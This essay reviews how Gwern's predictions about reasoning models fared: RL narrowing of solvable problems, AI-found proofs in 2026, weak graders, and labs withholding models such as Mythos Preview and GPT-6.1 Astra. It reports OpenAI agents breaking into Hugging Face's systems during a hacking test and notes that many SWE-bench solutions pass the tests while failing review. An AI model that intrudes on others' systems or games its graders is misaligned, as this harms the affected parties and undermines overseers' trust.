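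A model can reach the right number through a wrong argument, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand to check whether the original models were guessing. For 24 of 25 very hard questions that an original model got right on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, at least one of its solutions used a sound argument. On the AIME, the same was true for five out of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. The programming results also suggest that the models weren't just guessing, because it is very hard to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

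If this held generally, it would be a problem for Gwern's loop, in which each round is supposed to bring harder problems within reach of the next round's search. Here, training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Yue's group found that learning from a stronger model's transcripts widened that range, but a company at the frontier has no stronger model, only its own model and search. That search can include more than the repeated independent attempts that pass@k measures. The experiments were also small by commercial standards. The largest models had 32 billion parameters, and the main mathematics comparison used models trained on two standard problem sets. Yue's group attributed the narrowing to current methods and called for larger scale, better exploration and tasks with many steps.

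*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond what it started with. A curriculum arranges problems by difficulty, as Gwern had suggested doing for stricter standards of proof. A model learns almost nothing from a problem it solves once in a million attempts, but it might learn enough from an easier, related problem to solve the harder one more often.

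It is less clear how far the gains continue as developers use more computation for training. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* reports that, according to OpenAI staff, o3 took ten times as much training computation as o1. The improvement was large, but one tenfold increase can't show whether the next will help as much. The answer also depends on the measure. As training went on in Yue's experiments, accuracy on a single attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. All six training algorithms compared in that work also left a wide gap between the trained model's results in one attempt and the original model's in 256. So even on the pessimistic reading, developers could keep improving models for a long time by making them reliable at things they already do occasionally. Gwern expected the supply of computation to become the limit eventually.

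### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics became the best test of the objection, because a proof checker can verify a proof without an answer key. Petropolitan's guess about formal proofs was roughly right. In a project that began on 7 August 2026, Claude produced a Lean proof containing 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, and Anthropic lists two independent programs that check it.

New results came quickly too. In May, according to a timeline kept by Lean's developers, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Nexus had proved nine problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, without human help. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes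 equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American reported that Lean had certified that proof too.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It consisted of millions of lines of Lean, equivalent to more than 250,000 pages, with no conventional paper (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The Lean community soon verified it. A week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035, and in July, in the 2040s (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

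LGS had said that training on human annotations would never be enough *if* the problem lay far enough beyond the annotators. The proof is compatible with that in at least two ways. The Riemann hypothesis may never have been a thousand times harder than the problems people can annotate. Or Anthropic may have trained Claude partly on attempts graded by a proof checker, which was on LGS's own list of good sources of feedback. The proof can't settle this, because it doesn't show how Anthropic trained the model. But the objection now has little force as a practical forecast about mathematics, since nobody had an answer to the hypothesis to give Claude, and Claude helped to find one 22 months after the thread.

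"Helped" is accurate overall, though it may understate Claude's role in the final stretch. In a statement Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes setting out to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and guiding Claude to the right comparable situation in the real problem. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One of the suggestions that astonished Alpöge was to apply a certain transformation about √X times in a row when studying a sum of length X.

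In an earlier attempt in August, an unreleased Claude model failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a known bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic described the improvement as an unintended by-product of the original request and did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof. Comparing the two attempts suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered a good deal, but the comparison is loose. Alpöge's timeline of the successful attempt starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so Claude had more to build on by November.

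Gwern's question about value is still open. People chose the Riemann hypothesis as a target long before computers existed, so Claude did not have to judge whether it was worth proving. A checker also doesn't reward a proof for being readable. In August, Alpöge announced a solution to an old problem about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written" that it caused problems for readers. It resembles the rambling transcripts that Gwern had told developers to tolerate at first. Applying stricter standards later, as he proposed, would require someone or something to judge the writing.

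Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, treated the Riemann proof as an alarm. But the claim Mowshowitz quotes, that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", covers only tasks whose results can be tested.

### Work without an answer key

Outside that boundary, the hopeful argument is that a verifier needn't be perfect. A reply to *the problem with reasoners by aidan mclaughlin*, a LessWrong post that shared the essay, argued that the method needs only an evaluation slightly better than the model's own guesses. People can often recognise a good paragraph that they couldn't have written on the first try. If a model can do the same, its judgements can be used to train it, which weakens the argument that a program can never surpass its teacher.

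There is some evidence for this close to mathematics. Training OpenAI's o4-mini to detect mistakes deliberately added to proofs made it better at marking olympiad solutions, measured against the marks of professional mathematicians. When o3 wrote several solutions and the trained marker picked one, o3's score on the American olympiad rose by 32%. The method answers part of LGS's question, because whoever adds a mistake knows where it is, so nobody has to annotate anything. It did not work with weaker open models, which suggests that the marker has to be quite good to begin with.

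Fiction has no mistakes of that kind to plant, but reinforcement learning has still produced a model whose chapters beat the original reasoning model's in 64.7% of comparisons. A rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so the gain is real but modest. Because the model was trained on fiction, the result is evidence that developers can build a usable reward for writing, but it doesn't show whether skill at mathematics carries over to writing.

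Weak graders cause problems because a model in training learns whatever they reward. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives an example from programming, supposedly one of the easy cases. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic grading tests on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software repairs.

Reed argues more broadly that models become good at whatever they can practise. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to correct a single observed failure. Reed reasons that if skill spread easily, this would be a strange way to spend the money, and the developers would have demonstrated the spread by now, after well over a year of heavy reinforcement learning. Reed adds that most work has no record to practise on. There is, for example, "no Github for closing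 a Series B", a round of investment in a young company. The internet does contain plenty of advice about the board game Dominion, but Claude can write persuasively about its strategy without playing it well.

Reed has argued this rather than measured it, and admits that part of the argument is guesswork. Companies might buy narrow training environments because those are the fastest way to build a particular product, even if broader training would generalise. McLaughlin's comparisons are measurements, but they cover the first generation of reasoning models, before anyone had trained on the range of tasks that Gwern thought might bring a sudden change. Far transfer therefore remains much less certain than progress in mathematics, where the gains are hard to dispute because a checker can verify the results.

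If Reed is right, the missing feedback can come only from customers, voters, laboratories and battlefields. A simulation can't supply it, because the feedback depends on preferences that people reveal only when they respond to something real. Companies would then have to deploy their models to improve them. Gwern suggests nearly the opposite, that high running costs are a reason not to deploy them at all.

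## Did labs hide their best models, and did AI research become automated?

Gwern's case for holding a model back is strongest when chips are scarcer than money. A chip can't produce training data while it is serving customers, so every sale delays the next model. To take invented numbers, suppose a laboratory has $100 million worth of computation and its best model costs $10 per task. It can serve 10 million tasks at $12 each and make $20 million. Or it can use the computation to run the model on practice problems and train a successor on the successful attempts. If the successor does the same work for $1 per task, the next $100 million of computation serves 100 million tasks, and at $2 each the profit is $100 million. Gwern thought large savings like this were possible, since DeepSeek was charging about a twentieth as much for R1 as OpenAI charged for o1.

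In Kidd's post, running costs fall about tenfold a year, so removing the extra factor of 1,000 would take three years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that better methods cut costs about fourfold a year, which would make the wait five years. The training-data loop might shorten the wait, but few companies could keep buying chips for that long without selling something good.

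Commenters in the thread had other objections. Siebe pointed out that real users expose a model's weaknesses and that publicity from a release helps attract investors. Zedmor asked why OpenAI wouldn't make money from something it already had. Dentosal thought users were valuable because they bring new problems and can confirm that a solution worked, which is the feedback LGS couldn't find elsewhere. Another commenter noticed that OpenAI had left o1-pro out of its team plan, which promises not to train on customers' data, and concluded that the company was selling the model at a loss to collect conversations. That can't explain every lab's releases, because Anthropic said when it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it had never trained its generative models on customers' data, according to Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024).

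wassname noted in a comment that outsiders who can use a model can train their own models on its answers and start from the developer's "elevated starting point", which gives labs a reason to withhold their best models.

The choice also matters to people outside the companies. Ord argued in an essay for Forethought that if the extra computation goes into serving customers, the first human-level models will have less impact, much as Kidd had hoped. If it goes into training, the effects are harder to predict and could include a form of recursive self-improvement.

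### The missing Claude

Gwern's main example of a withheld model was a large Claude that Anthropic had supposedly kept private and distilled into Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis had already disputed the "failures" of Claude 3.5 Opus, the larger model in the same family. It reported that Anthropic had finished training Opus, that the model performed well, and that Anthropic had used it to generate synthetic data and score outputs during Sonnet's training (quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*). Anthropic's own account, given a month earlier in a Bloomberg report excerpted by Willison (2024), was vaguer. The company said it had taken Opus 3.5 off its website as a marketing decision. Amodei still planned to release the model but would not give a date, and it never came out.

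Amodei contradicted the story two weeks after Gwern's comment. In his essay on DeepSeek, he wrote that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model "in any way" to train 3.5 Sonnet, "contrary to some rumors".

Anthropic released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original in June 2024 and an upgrade that October. Users made up their own names for the October version, such as "3.5.1" in the title of Zvi's *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* and "3.6" in Gwern's comment.

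Amodei's dates fit the June version. He said that Anthropic had trained Sonnet between 9 and 12 months earlier, which Willison (2025) worked out as roughly January to April 2024. He also wrote that 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, so that also points to June. But SemiAnalysis had said that Opus helped to *improve* Sonnet, which could easily describe the October upgrade.

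Reading the denial as leaving Gwern's claim untouched is possible but strained. Amodei was answering a rumour about Opus, the version of Sonnet on sale in January 2025 was the October one, and "in any way" is broad enough to rule out synthetic data and scoring as well as ordinary distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* presents it as a denial of the whole story. Gwern's example was probably wrong, and at best it rests on one firm's report.

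Gwern's guess that Google had an unannounced larger reasoning model held up better. Google released one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025, though it may still have been in training when Gwern wrote. The release doesn't show that Google distilled the small model from it. If Google was hiding Gemini 2.5 Pro, it didn't do so for long.

### Which models did companies hold back?

In 2025 the leading companies mostly released their strong models within months. OpenAI put o3 on sale in April, four months after announcing it. The closest match to Gwern's argument that a costly model may not be worth serving was GPT-4.5, a very large and expensive model, but OpenAI did release it, in February. In April the company announced that developers would lose access to it in July, because the newer GPT-4.1 did similar work for much less.

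That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, was the first Anthropic had published without selling the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

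The public got a model of this class nine weeks later. According to mythos.one, a site of personal notes on the models, Claude Fable 5 was released on 9 June and passed risky requests to an older model. The US government then banned foreign use of Fable 5. Amodei reportedly told the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that this meant Anthropic couldn't make the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." By September Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.1, to the general public.

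In the summer, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of hacking ability. The pause covered some training for a new model called Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in. OpenAI held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. By then it had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives these dates and says that the company delayed parts of the release while it strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of cyber risk.

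Astra came out in September as GPT-6 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

### Safety or scarce chips?

From outside, a model that a company withholds for safety looks the same as one it withholds to save computation. One way to tell them apart is by how the company uses its chips. In Gwern's account, the lab stops serving customers so it can train more, but OpenAI stopped training runs. It also began requiring models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them, according to the company's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. A company whose only aim was to get the next model sooner would be unlikely to do either.

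Mythos Preview also fits Gwern's account poorly because Anthropic gave outsiders computation, with mythos.one listing up to $100 million in usage credits for the partners. Cost may still have been part of the reason for the limited release. The same site lists a reported price of $25 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for Mythos Preview, and its page *How to Use Claude Mythos* lists Fable 5.1 at $10. Whatever the motive, Anthropic offered an expensive model to a few organisations first and a cheaper one to everybody later, as Gwern expected.

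Delays also cost the companies money. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra left OpenAI with a model that it had paid to train and could not sell, which counts against the cynical view that it was just advertising how dangerous its product was. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to carry on, while both companies were preparing to go public.

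It is not known whether OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra's transcripts to train GPT-6.2. Doing so would make sense under Gwern's argument, since the company had already paid for the model. But training on transcripts from a model that fell short on safety could pass its unsafe behaviour on to the new model.

The models behind some of the mathematical results of 2026 come closest to what Gwern described. An internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes question in September, and an unreleased Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Outsiders have seen the proofs but not the models. The companies have not announced a safety reason for withholding these models, and may not have finished testing them. Gwern's prediction that outsiders may never see the intermediate models looks right for some of them. Gwern's reason has much less support, because when companies have explained why they withheld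 a model, they have cited danger rather than the price of chips.

### What happened to o4 and o5?

Gwern expected a smarter model every three to six months, and OpenAI roughly kept to that. It released o3 and a smaller model called o4-mini on 16 April 2025, and GPT-5 on 7 August. OpenAI built reasoning into GPT-5 instead of continuing its separate line of reasoning models, and it never released a full o4 or anything called o5. The release of o4-mini suggests that OpenAI at least planned a larger o4, but doesn't prove that it trained one.

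A commenter called moozooh had predicted some of this, believing that OpenAI already had a GPT-5 in January 2025 and was using it privately as a teacher. moozooh thought Altman was reluctant to release it because it would be hard to sell, being less intelligent than o3 and too slow for conversation. This commercial reason for withholding a model doesn't depend on the loop. But the GPT-5 that OpenAI eventually sold seems to have been a different kind of model. SemiAnalysis later reported that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, and that for 18 months OpenAI's improvements came only from reinforcement learning and other training applied on top.

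If so, moozooh was right about the base of o1 and o3, and the commenter who thought o3 was bigger was wrong. The report also supports Gwern's view that a lab could keep producing better models without a larger network. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from old models' transcripts rather than from new problems and more computation.

### Has AI research become automated?

According to Gwern, OpenAI's staff believed that o4 or o5 would automate AI research and "finish off the rest". If GPT-5 counts as the successor to those models, this did not happen.

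In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" but was still working toward an automated AI researcher, which it aimed to have by March 2028. That would be more than three years after Gwern's comment and several generations after any model that could have been called o5.

People outside OpenAI shared the belief. In January 2025 Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also thought a country with a temporary lead might be able to make it last, because AI systems can eventually help build smarter ones. This is close to the takeoff in Gwern's sentence, but Amodei did not tie it to a particular model, and he expected it to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

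In the thread, wassname suggested that automation might spread from a system that was superhuman only at mathematics, code and robotics. Such a system could build more computers, and the extra computation could then go into less exact subjects such as politics and poetry. But automating part of the research doesn't speed up the whole by the same proportion. If AI systems do the quick half of the work and people still do the slow half, the project takes at least half as long as before.

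### Could DeepSeek keep up?

Gwern thought that DeepSeek would fall behind because it could not get enough hardware. In Gwern's view, training by search uses so much computation that a shortage of money and chips matters more than before. wassname doubted that anyone could keep the method secret, since staff change jobs and spies exist. Gwern agreed, but replied that "scaling was never a secret" and that labs still had to do it.

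The hardware gap between DeepSeek and the major American companies was fairly small at the time. Amodei's essay cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and guesses that this was within a factor of two or three of what the American companies had. He expected American export controls to widen the gap greatly with the next generation of chips. He thought DeepSeek had matched o1 so quickly because companies were still spending very little on reinforcement learning. Going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and almost any laboratory with a good base model could afford that. He expected this to end soon, once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions.

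Amodei did not think that smuggling or Chinese chips would close the gap. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips, but hardly $100 billion. In an earlier op-ed, he and Matt Pottinger had called Huawei's best chips "substantially less capable" than Nvidia's and doubted that China could make enough of them. Amodei had an interest in this conclusion because he was arguing for tighter controls on a competitor's supplies.

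Chinese models have nonetheless stayed close to American ones. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, "rattled Silicon Valley" by approaching the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Its developer, Moonshot AI, faces the same chip shortage as DeepSeek. K3's performance counts against the stronger form of Gwern's argument, in which followers without enough hardware drop out of the race. It is compatible with the weaker prediction, added in the Stargate edit, that DeepSeek would not overtake the American labs.

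Followers have some advantages that a count of chips leaves out. They know which methods worked, and they can train on the answers of any model the leaders release, as wassname pointed out. They can't do this with a withheld model, so their shortage of hardware may matter more if American companies keep more of their best models private.
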